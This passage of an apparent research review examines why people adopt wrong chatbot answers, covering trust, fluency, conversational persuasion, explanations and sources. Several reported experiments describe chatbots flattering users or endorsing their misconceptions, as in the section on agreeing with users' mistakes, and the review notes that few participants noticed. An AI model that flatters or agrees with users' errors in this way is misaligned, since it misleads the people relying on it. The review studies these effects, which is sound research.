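The same analysis found that time pressure raised cognitive surrender, but the effect was barely significant (p = .044). It compared people who adopted the wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle, leaving out those who rejected it but got the puzzle wrong. Among people who rejected the wrong answer, about three quarters solved the puzzle without a time limit, but only about a third did so in 30 seconds. Most of the apparent rise in surrender therefore comes from more people rejecting the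 chatbot's answer and then getting the puzzle wrong on their own.

Relying on the chatbot also helped more under time pressure. Averaged over correct and wrong advice, frequent users got about 42 percent of the puzzles right under the 30-second limit, compared with 33 percent for people working alone. Without a limit, the figures were 50 and 47 percent. The chatbot was right half the time, which was better than most people could do alone in 30 seconds. People chose how often to use the chatbot, so the comparison isn't exact, but frequent and rare users scored about the same on a short intelligence test.

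### Do people expect the chatbot to struggle?

The second prediction depends on people judging AI by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found in laboratory experiments that they do. People took an AI's failure on a task humans find easy, or its success on one humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. This can mislead them, because an AI that fails at something easy may still be very good at other things.

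*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives less support to this idea. The researchers had 577 people work on diagrams with an AI tool and planted errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of its output, on either easier or harder diagrams. People who saw more errors used the tool less. To the researchers' surprise, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured how much people used the tool, so it doesn't show whether they became better at rejecting a particular wrong diagram.

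People may also be slow to learn where a system is weak. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. A user who believes this and sees a chatbot answer history questions well will expect it to answer film trivia well too.

Yazan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people discount a chatbot's answers to questions they think are hard for it. Participants could check the chatbot's answers online, and after each question they rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. Of everything the researchers measured, this rating had the strongest link with adoption. Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot adopted wrong answers much less often, but they also rejected correct answers much more often.

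However, the ratings came after the answers. Someone who finds that Google contradicts the chatbot will reject its answer and then report that the question was hard for the chatbot. This probably explains some of the link. To find out how much, an experiment would have to ask people for ratings before they saw the reply, or vary the difficulty itself.

### Trust, intelligence and enjoyment of thinking

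Shaw and Nave asked participants how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. They also gave them a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice once they had asked for it, and people with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to.

Trust and fluid intelligence both had large effects. For someone who would otherwise follow wrong advice 80 percent of the time, the statistical model implies a rate of about 93 percent if their trust were one standard deviation higher, and about 48 percent if their fluid intelligence were one standard deviation higher. People who enjoyed thinking did better when the chatbot's advice was wrong, but once they had opened the chat, they followed wrong advice about as often as anyone else.

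In the second experiment, trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice, but fluid intelligence and enjoyment of thinking did not. This may be because the analysis seems to have counted correct and wrong advice together, so an intelligent person who accepts good advice and rejects bad advice could have the same score as someone who accepts and rejects at random. In the pooled data, all three traits predicted whether people adopted a wrong answer or rejected it and solved the puzzle. This comparison favours people who are good at puzzles, because rejecting the advice counts only if the person then finds the right answer.

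Trust in AI is therefore the only trait consistently linked to adoption, but Shaw and Nave measured it after the puzzles. People who had just accepted several answers from a chatbot, with no sign that any were wrong, may have trusted AI more as a result. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust at the end. Measuring it a week before the experiment would give better evidence that trust causes adoption.

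### Familiarity, literacy and a friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues also found that when the chatbot was wrong, participants were less accurate if they trusted chatbots or felt familiar with the topic, and more accurate if they felt confident in their answer, knew more about chatbots or thought the question was hard for a chatbot. The table shows how often a typical participant would agree with the chatbot, as estimated from the researchers' statistical models. Each row changes one factor, and if that factor is a rating, it increases by one standard deviation. The margins of error are wide.

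| | Adopts a wrong answer | Accepts a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical participant, neutral chatbot | 35% | 75% |
| More trust in chatbots | 53% | 84% |
| More familiar with the topic | 46% | 81% |
| Knows more about chatbots | 32% | 72% |
| Thinks the question is harder for the chatbot | 8% | 39% |
| Warm chatbot | 53% | 85% |

The two columns rise and fall together, so trusting and sceptical participants differed mainly in how much they agreed with the chatbot, and only slightly in how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones.

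Familiarity made people more vulnerable, perhaps because even "familiar" participants probably knew very little. Average familiarity was only about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7. Someone who vaguely remembers that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal may recognize the planted answer to the man-eater question and feel sure of it.

Yazan and colleagues measured chatbot literacy by asking people how well they understood seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". People who scored higher were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they weren't significantly less likely to adopt its wrong answer. Each question had four options, so literacy may have helped mainly by leading people who rejected the planted answer to choose the correct one instead of another wrong one. Literacy did not lead people to check more. The researchers suggest that literate users judge what they find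 more critically, but they didn't record what people read on the pages they visited.

The warm chatbot gave the same information as the neutral one, but added emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to keep talking. Its warmth did not significantly change accuracy, but people agreed with its wrong answers more than with the neutral chatbot's. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers (p = .030). It was almost the same size for correct answers (p = .057), so warmth probably made people somewhat more agreeable in general. Few participants seem to have been aware of the effect, since only seven mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it.

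### Novices and experts

Experts follow advice less than novices do, even when the advice is good. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Jussupow and colleagues on radiologists. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that how expert people feel matters most. This is a problem if people misjudge their own knowledge, as the students who tried out Jones and colleagues' questions did when they were much more confident than accurate.

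Wolczynski and colleagues then ran an experiment on personal finance decisions in which the AI's advice was always appropriate. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of it over time, although they never learned whether it was right. The researchers attribute this to fatigue from comparing each recommendation with their own view. When the AI sometimes held back its advice, these participants accepted more of what it did offer, while less confident participants tended to accept less. A knowledgeable user who rejects a planted error may therefore have spotted it, or may have stopped paying attention to the advice.

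Novices can also be misled when a chatbot agrees with their own mistaken ideas, because its agreement can look like independent confirmation. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) had novices solve a complex problem with a chatbot that either endorsed or corrected their misconceptions. Participants relied on unhelpful replies in 47.4 percent of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3 percent with the corrective one. Only the corrective chatbot significantly improved their performance, yet participants rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent did not notice that the agreeable one was flattering them. The experiment had no expert group, so it can't show how much knowledge would have protected people.

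Knowledge helped the mathematics learners recognize wrong feedback, but it did much less for the security experts who left a fixed encryption key in code that ran correctly. Expertise seems to protect people when it makes a particular error easy to check and something prompts them to check it.

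## Do fluent, friendly conversations make wrong answers more convincing?

A chatbot's reply is usually easy to read, comes as part of a conversation, sounds friendly, and often agrees with what the user has already said. Each of these features could separately affect whether people adopt a wrong answer. The best causal evidence is for live conversation, because people adopt a wrong answer much more often after discussing it with a language model than after reading it in a single line. One small experiment found that agreeing with a user's mistakes also does harm. Experiments on friendly tone have had conflicting results. Readable prose makes statements in general more believable, but the experiments below did not vary readability on its own in a chatbot's wrong answers.

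### Easy reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a message, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign that the message is true. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, who found that people more often judged a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. Repetition also makes a claim seem more likely to be true, because a claim that someone has heard or read before is easier to process.

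Judging an answer by its fluency is often reasonable, since people who understand a subject can usually explain it more clearly than people who don't. This fails with chatbots because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, correct and hallucinated replies can be equally fluent.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, measured fluency in two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people. Participants rated the credibility of short answers to general questions, such as what to do if you meet a wolf. Half the answers contained planted errors, some of which a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. The wolf answer, for instance, advised making loud noises to avoid being noticed. Three groups received identical content in different formats. One saw each answer as an encyclopedia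 entry, another watched a recording of a chatbot typing it out, and the third heard a voice assistant speak it.

People found the typed chatbot answers about as easy to understand as the encyclopedia entries, with average ratings of 5.95 and 5.97 out of 7 in the first experiment and 5.77 and 5.90 in the second. Ease of reading therefore can't explain any difference in how much people believed the two. Participants who found the text easier to process did rate it as more credible, but they rated its ease at the end, and someone who believes a text may remember it as clear. Anderl and colleagues suggest making the same text harder to read to test whether ease affects credibility.

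### The look of a conversation

Errors seem harder to spot in a chatbot's answer than in an encyclopedia entry with the same content. In Anderl and colleagues' second experiment, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when a chatbot typed them. The first experiment found no significant difference between the two formats, so the evidence is modest. It is stronger for the voice assistant, because people did worse with it than with the encyclopedia in both experiments. Brand names made no difference. Participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots in general, but they found particular answers more credible when a chatbot gave them.

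*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 405 people in Poland. Each participant read two true and two false health texts, all presented as either online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that most people with high blood pressure don't need medication. On a scale from 1 to 5, the false texts' ratings averaged 2.17 as articles, 2.56 as ChatGPT conversations and 2.83 as forum posts. The format made no significant difference to ratings of the true texts, which averaged between 3.09 and 3.20.

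The forum result suggests that the effect isn't specific to AI. But the formats differed in more than conversational style. The articles had a photograph, and the forum posts came from a username that suggested medical expertise. People who often used language models were no more or less likely than others to believe the false texts in the ChatGPT format.

Participants in these experiments only read or watched someone else's conversation, but Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people ask a chatbot a question themselves. According to a Penn State news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose one question from a list and received a false answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger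 can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who received the more conversational version rated the false information as more credible.

Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. They argue that a conversational style makes this belief less likely to come to mind, so people trust the chatbot more. The explanation is plausible but not well established. A belief that machines lack feelings isn't obviously a reason to doubt a claim about cancer treatment. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar gave a different explanation, that conversation makes the chatbot seem more like a social presence. Anderl and colleagues likewise found that people felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when a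 chatbot typed the answer. Neither team manipulated these impressions directly, so it is unclear which of them, if any, causes people to believe the chatbot's answers.

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a chance to verify the reply would help. The chat gave participants either no way to verify it, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a verification button they had to click before continuing, or a button they could click if they wished. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the result for the optional button is, by itself, weak evidence that checking lowers trust.

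### A live conversation against a one-line hint

These experiments all measured whether people believed a reply, not whether they adopted it as their own answer. Jones and colleagues measured adoption in their third experiment, with 420 psychology undergraduates. Everyone again received advice on five questions, but this time only about half discussed the questions with GPT-4.5. The rest saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, with no reasons.

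The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. The advice on this question was always wrong. After a conversation, 42 percent of participants adopted the wrong answer, compared with 17 percent after the hint. About 3 percent would have switched by chance, according to the researchers' formula. Conversation was more persuasive than the hint whether the assistant had been right or wrong before, and whether or not participants had received feedback on their earlier answers.

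This is the clearest evidence that a conversation with a language model makes people adopt wrong answers, but it doesn't show which part of the conversation is responsible. The model gave arguments, answered objections and wrote far more text than the hint contained. A fixed page with the same arguments would have been a better comparison, because it would have lacked only the back-and-forth. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones, which suggests that the arguments matter more than the number of exchanges.

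*Is That Clear?* (2026) isolates the effect of a chatbot asking the user a clarifying question before it answers. Participants agreed with 52 percent of incorrect responses when the chatbot had asked such a question and 39 percent when it had not. Agreement with correct responses rose too, from 61 to 76 percent. With the questions, people were more willing to agree (the signal detection criterion c fell from zero to about −0.4) but hardly any better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones (d′ was about 0.6 without the questions and 0.7 with them).

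People most often accepted errors closely connected to the clarifying question. Participants who had gone through the questions agreed with 60 percent of the responses containing such errors and 43 percent of those with errors elsewhere. Perhaps people assume that a chatbot will get a detail right if it has asked about it.

### Language models against human advisors

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisors. They recruited American adults through Prolific and kept 386 after exclusions. Of these, 123 served as advisors and 263 made the decisions, talking to either a human advisor or GPT-5. The researchers told both the human advisors and the model which answer to argue for, and described both to participants only as "an advisor". After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer.

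Participants ended up agreeing with the language model 83 percent of the time and with the human advisors 65 percent of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported the participant's original answer. In the final conversation the advisor always disagreed, so the agreement rates from that conversation measure how often people changed their minds.

| | Language model | Human advisor |
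|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the advisor, all conversations | 83% | 65% |
| Switched in the final conversation | 71% | 48% |
| Switched when the advisor was arguing for a correct answer | 78% | 65% |
| Switched when the advisor was arguing for a wrong answer | 63% | 33% |

The second row is calculated from the group averages. The last row matters most here because it shows that people switched to a wrong answer nearly twice as often when a language model argued for it.

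The model's arguments probably explain much of the gap. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and it used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for human advisors. Human advisors often didn't know the subject, and 35 percent of their conversations in support of a correct answer contained a false statement. One told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Unlike the model, they also did badly when arguing for a wrong answer they had themselves rejected, succeeding 26 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when they had originally believed it.

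The AI label seems to have mattered less. About half of the participants with a human advisor believed they were talking to an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the rest. The human advisors were other paid participants with no special expertise, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than knowledgeable humans, and a physics teacher might have been as persuasive as GPT-5.

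### Is the truth easier to argue for?

If conversation let people test an argument, true answers should win more often than false ones. Jones and colleagues expected this advantage, but their first two experiments did not show it in the final conversation, which was about a question each participant felt unsure of. In the fourth experiment, where people were about 90 percent confident on average, advisors were more persuasive overall when they argued for the truth. The advantage was 32 points for human advisors, which was clearly significant, and 15 points for the language model, just short of significance.

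The third experiment's results are more encouraging about conversation. The table covers participants who received no feedback and counts only those of the first four questions on which the assistant disagreed with them.

| Assistant's answer | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 25% |
| Wrong | 48% | 32% |

Conversation increased adoption of wrong answers by 16 points and adoption of correct answers by 56. It made people easier to mislead but also much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.9 compared with −0.2 for the hints. Each participant's assistant was either always right or always wrong on these questions, so the rows compare different people. Part of the improvement in telling correct answers from wrong ones came from models abandoning their assigned positions. Across the experiments, they did this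 in 8 percent of conversations about false answers and almost never when the answer was true.

Jones and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found that the advantage of true answers depended on people's initial confidence. At 50 percent confidence, the chatbot was only about 1 point more persuasive when arguing for the truth. At 90 percent, the gap was about 17 points. Most of that gap came from people who were confident in a correct answer. Even so, the researchers' statistical model predicts that someone who is 90 percent confident in a correct answer will still switch to the wrong one about 60 percent of the time. People usually ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where true answers have almost no advantage.

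### Politeness, warmth and praise

A friendly tone might lower people's guard, and people did adopt more wrong answers from the warm chatbot that answered the question about man-eating animals. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found the opposite for politeness. They gave 196 students at a public university and a military academy a hard quiz of 30 four-option questions. One group had no AI, and two had a simulated chatbot that was wrong on nine randomly chosen questions. The chatbot wrote either neutral text or the same text with polite phrases such as "with respect" added.

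Students without AI got 39 percent of the questions right, compared with 68 percent for those using the neutral chatbot and 69 percent for those using the polite one. Pak and colleagues report that students gave the planted answer on 25 percent of trials with the neutral chatbot and 20 percent with the polite one, and gave the chatbot's correct answer on 64 and 62 percent, respectively.

These figures seem to be shares of all 30 questions. If students with the polite chatbot had accepted only 62 percent of its 21 correct answers, they would have got 13 of those questions right. Even if they had also answered correctly every time they rejected a planted error, they would have scored about 67 percent overall, below their actual 69 percent. Dividing by only the relevant questions gives much higher rates.

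| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 91% | 89% |
| Adopted the planted answer | 83% | 67% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Willingness to follow advice (c) | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Pak and colleagues used different signal detection formulas, apparently on the uncorrected shares. They described the benefit of politeness as modest, but it looks larger after the correction. They also described both groups as leaning slightly towards caution, but the corrected rates show that both leaned heavily towards accepting whatever the chatbot wrote.

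The polite chatbot wasn't really friendly, though. For the question about who designed Hearst Castle, the researchers asked a language model to add polite phrases while making the text less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry. The result was rather stilted, and the wrong version ended with the remark that the invented architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a reader could take as a hint of doubt. Students also found the quiz more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot. Pak and colleagues think politeness made them pay more attention, but awkward prose could have had the same effect, as the fluency account would predict.

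Changing a chatbot's tone almost always changes something else. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied the warmth of a chatbot's answers and how closely they fitted the user's situation, but both changes also altered how readable the answers were. Warmth alone had a significant effect on persuasion, but the effect was no longer significant after controlling for readability. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of tone from that of readability.

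Jones and colleagues found that flattery, another form of friendliness, went along with persuasion. They had GPT-5.5 label the tactics in every conversation. When a language model disagreed with a participant, the odds that it persuaded them were about 1.8 times as high if it used flattery, after accounting for other tactics. A model might flatter someone because that person is already starting to agree, so the researchers also looked only at the model's first message. Flattery there went along with odds about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation.

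The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so these figures are correlations. The model probably flattered some people more than others for reasons they couldn't measure. Flattery can't be essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it used flattery in only 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

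A chatbot can agree with a user without praising them, and Bo tested agreement separately. Twenty-four students with basic knowledge of machine learning had to improve two faulty programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted conceptual mistakes, such as a dataset in which one group outnumbered the other by ten to one. Every student used both chatbots, one for each program.

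The researchers encouraged participants to tell the chatbot what they thought was wrong. A separate language model, which had the solutions, checked each message for misconceptions and passed any it found to the chatbot. One chatbot then endorsed the misconception, and the other corrected it. The researchers wanted the two to behave alike when a message contained no misconception. Because each participant used both chatbots, it is fairly clear that agreement caused the difference in results.

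The gap in reliance on unhelpful replies, 47.4 percent against 3 percent, mostly reflects how often each chatbot misled people, because a chatbot that corrects misconceptions gives few unhelpful replies to rely on. The gap is weaker evidence of how gullible people were once misled. The corrective chatbot also received information drawn from the solutions, an advantage that an ordinary chatbot lacks.

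The 71 percent of participants who noticed no difference had used both chatbots in the same study. Someone who uses only an agreeable chatbot is even less likely to notice, because they have nothing to compare it with.

Chatbots often mix agreement with correction when they reply to a false belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how well people pick up the correction, using language models' replies to false statements. Crowdworkers saw four kinds of reply: an explicit correction, an indirect correction, agreement followed by an indirect correction, and agreement alone. The researchers measured whether people then rated the false statement as less accurate. Most forms of correction did not reliably convey that the statement was false, so a user can keep a mistaken belief even after reading a reply that contradicts it.

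## Do explanations and sources help people notice wrong answers?

Chatbots usually explain their answers and often link to sources. Researchers have hoped that this would help people catch errors, because the reasons given for a wrong answer must be flawed and a reader may spot the flaw. But any reason, good or bad, may make an answer look better supported. In most of the experiments below, explanations made people accept more wrong answers, but they often raised acceptance of correct answers by more. Links to reliable sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, although most people never opened them.

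An explanation here means the reasons a chatbot gives for its answer. These reasons don't necessarily describe how the model reached the answer, because a language model can write a plausible case for an answer it was given.

### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

Before their experiment with the invented chatbot Theta, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person answered three questions while thinking aloud, including whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. They could ask ChatGPT as many follow-up questions as they liked and open any sources it offered, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

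ChatGPT's first answer was correct 34 times, and people ended up agreeing with it 33 times. It was wrong 13 times, and they agreed with it nine times. The researchers then had people try the same questions again with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong." People changed their final answer on only three of 47 questions.

Sources and contradictions seemed to help more. Over both rounds, people gave the correct answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant had to calculate how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until a source showed the mistake. Other people grew suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. It told one of them that Paris had hosted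 the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each had hosted twice.

Nine of the 16 believed that ChatGPT's reasons were at least a partly accurate account of how it reached its answer. People who believe this may give the reasons too much weight.

### Explanations and links tested separately

Sixteen people are too few to measure rates, so Kim and colleagues tested explanations and links in the Theta experiment, with 308 people after exclusions. They chose questions that fewer than half of 50 people had answered correctly in a pilot. Each participant saw every combination once: a correct or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real, mostly accurate pages.

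| What came with the answer | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answer sounded more likely. Many participants would have chosen the wrong answer even without Theta, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

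Explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. Links to sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by 6. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but links clearly affected correct and wrong answers differently. Adding an explanation to the links erased most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

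The best combination depends on how often the chatbot is right. Theta was right half the time, and people did best with links alone. If the acceptance rates in the table held for a better chatbot, links with an explanation would give higher overall accuracy once it was right more than about 57 percent of the time. Current chatbots do much better than that on most factual questions, so people would probably make more mistakes without explanations.

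When Theta was wrong, people were also more confident in their answers if it gave an explanation (5.5 out of 7) or links (5.4) than if it gave a bare answer (4.9). After a bare wrong answer, 65 percent wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 percent after a wrong answer with an explanation.

### Few people opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but ignored them and 20 percent when there were no links. The people who opened links may already have been more careful, so the links may have helped less than these figures suggest.

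Even so, people who opened a link kept the wrong answer 63 percent of the time. For the question about South America's population, the links led to general statistics pages, so readers had to find two figures and compare them.

Contradictions within an explanation took less work to find. One wrong explanation claimed that skin contains more water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83 percent when it was consistent, and 73 percent when there was no explanation. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Readers still usually accepted the answer when they only had to compare two numbers in the same paragraph.

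### Checking claims with ChatGPT

An earlier, smaller experiment had similar results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers judge the truth of claims that other workers had written to fool people. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. The researchers planted no errors, but GPT-3.5, which wrote the explanations, reached the wrong verdict on 22 percent of the claims even with ten Wikipedia passages to work from.

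| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

The columns sort claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict, even for groups that never saw that explanation. Across all claims, people did about as well with explanations (74 percent) as with passages (73 percent), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help.

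People who noticed that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself. According to one explanation, the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York was false. But it gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. One participant wrote, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

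When the explanation was wrong, accuracy was 43 percent for people who also saw the passages and 35 percent for people who saw only the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance with groups of 16 people. People who saw both spent as long as those who saw only the passages, so they probably read the passages. They were still less accurate than the passages-only group when the explanation was wrong. Perhaps a person who has read a verdict reads the evidence with that verdict in mind.

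Later fact-checking experiments found similar harm. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), wrong labels misled crowd workers who saw a language model's labels and explanations, although the workers felt less confident when relying on the model led them into error. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered experiment with political headlines, found that a model's fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested explanations from a system that debates a claim before giving a verdict. When the verdict was wrong, the explanation misled readers even if a fact-check from Snopes, a website run by human fact-checkers, appeared beside it.

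### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each judged eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. A language model gave a verdict on each claim with a percentage for its certainty, and participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. One group also read reasons for the verdict, a second read reasons for the model's certainty or doubt, and a third got no reasons. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

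Participants used correct verdicts 73 percent of the time and wrong ones 36 percent. For wrong verdicts, the rate was 39 percent with reasons for the verdict, 32 percent with reasons for the certainty, and 36 percent with no reasons. These differences could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have the evidence.

The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. Giving reasons for the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4 points, almost the same as in the Theta experiment. Groups of about 70 people are too small to detect a difference of that size. The 36 percent is also hard to compare with Theta's figures, because participants could reject a verdict without committing to the opposite one.

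How much people read is better evidence. Of the 208 participants, 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. It probably helped that the documents were in the window and that the instructions described the evidence as reasonably reliable. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, since 83 percent of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent of the other two groups.

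### Arguments for both answers

To avoid misleading users with one-sided reasons, a chatbot could argue for both answers and let them choose. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this raised users' accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on claims it got right. At these rates, arguing for both sides improves overall accuracy only if the chatbot is wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

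People in this group never saw ChatGPT's own verdict, so they could not copy it, which may account for much of both changes. In 27 percent of their written comments, people also reported that both arguments had come to the same conclusion, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the false side. They would not have this clue with a model that argued well for any position.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested arguments for both sides on people who could also question the model. Their 192 participants answered four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. The model's "guess", meaning its answer when the researchers asked it directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Everyone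 first answered alone and later talked with the model. Half read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation.

The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People who read them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't. The model alone would have scored 75 percent. On questions where the model's guess was wrong, however, people who read both arguments were more accurate (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues show those rates only in a chart, but the overall figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. The model guessed wrong on one question in four, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the 4-point overall gap means a gap of about 16 points on those questions.

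The researchers had not planned to test for this result. They had predicted that the arguments would make people better at following the model when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong, but found no significant evidence of this. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's guess overall, so the arguments may mostly have made them more cautious.

Each participant had one question with a wrong guess, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had argued for the correct answer, so there was no error left to catch. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together by rephrasing their questions.

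*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them correct, and judged whether each one was correct. Each group had 25 people. The last column below shows discrimination, calculated from the published rates with the signal detection formula.

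| What came with the answer | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| A summary of that working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the reasons for and against helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who read the model's full working told them apart at least as well, and both groups had an overall accuracy of 60.4 percent. People who read the reasons for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a drop from 54 to 47 percent could easily be chance.

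Participants rated the one-sided reasons as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those reasons afterwards. They rated the full working as the least helpful.

The newest work on opposing arguments is more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate does lead people to correct themselves.

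### When an explanation makes checking easier

Most of these results fit the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people check an answer when checking takes little effort. An explanation helps if it makes the error easier to find, but one that only adds words gives people another reason to agree. Theta's explanations mostly only added words, because a paragraph about Brazil's population is no easier to verify than a yes or no. Links made checking easier for the minority who opened them, and documents in the same window made it easier for nearly everyone.

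Two other experiments support this. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about a dataset, and some people got citations showing the analysis steps behind each claim. They judged wrong claims to be less accurate than people who got the program code or no explanation did, presumably because the steps were easier to read than code. The experiment did not measure whether people adopted the claims. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added GPT-4's comments to another AI's predictions of people's incomes and of whether defendants would reoffend. Comments on every feature of a case did not significantly improve decisions, whether they appeared together or one by one. When an algorithm picked out a few informative comments, people became more accurate and relied less on wrong predictions.

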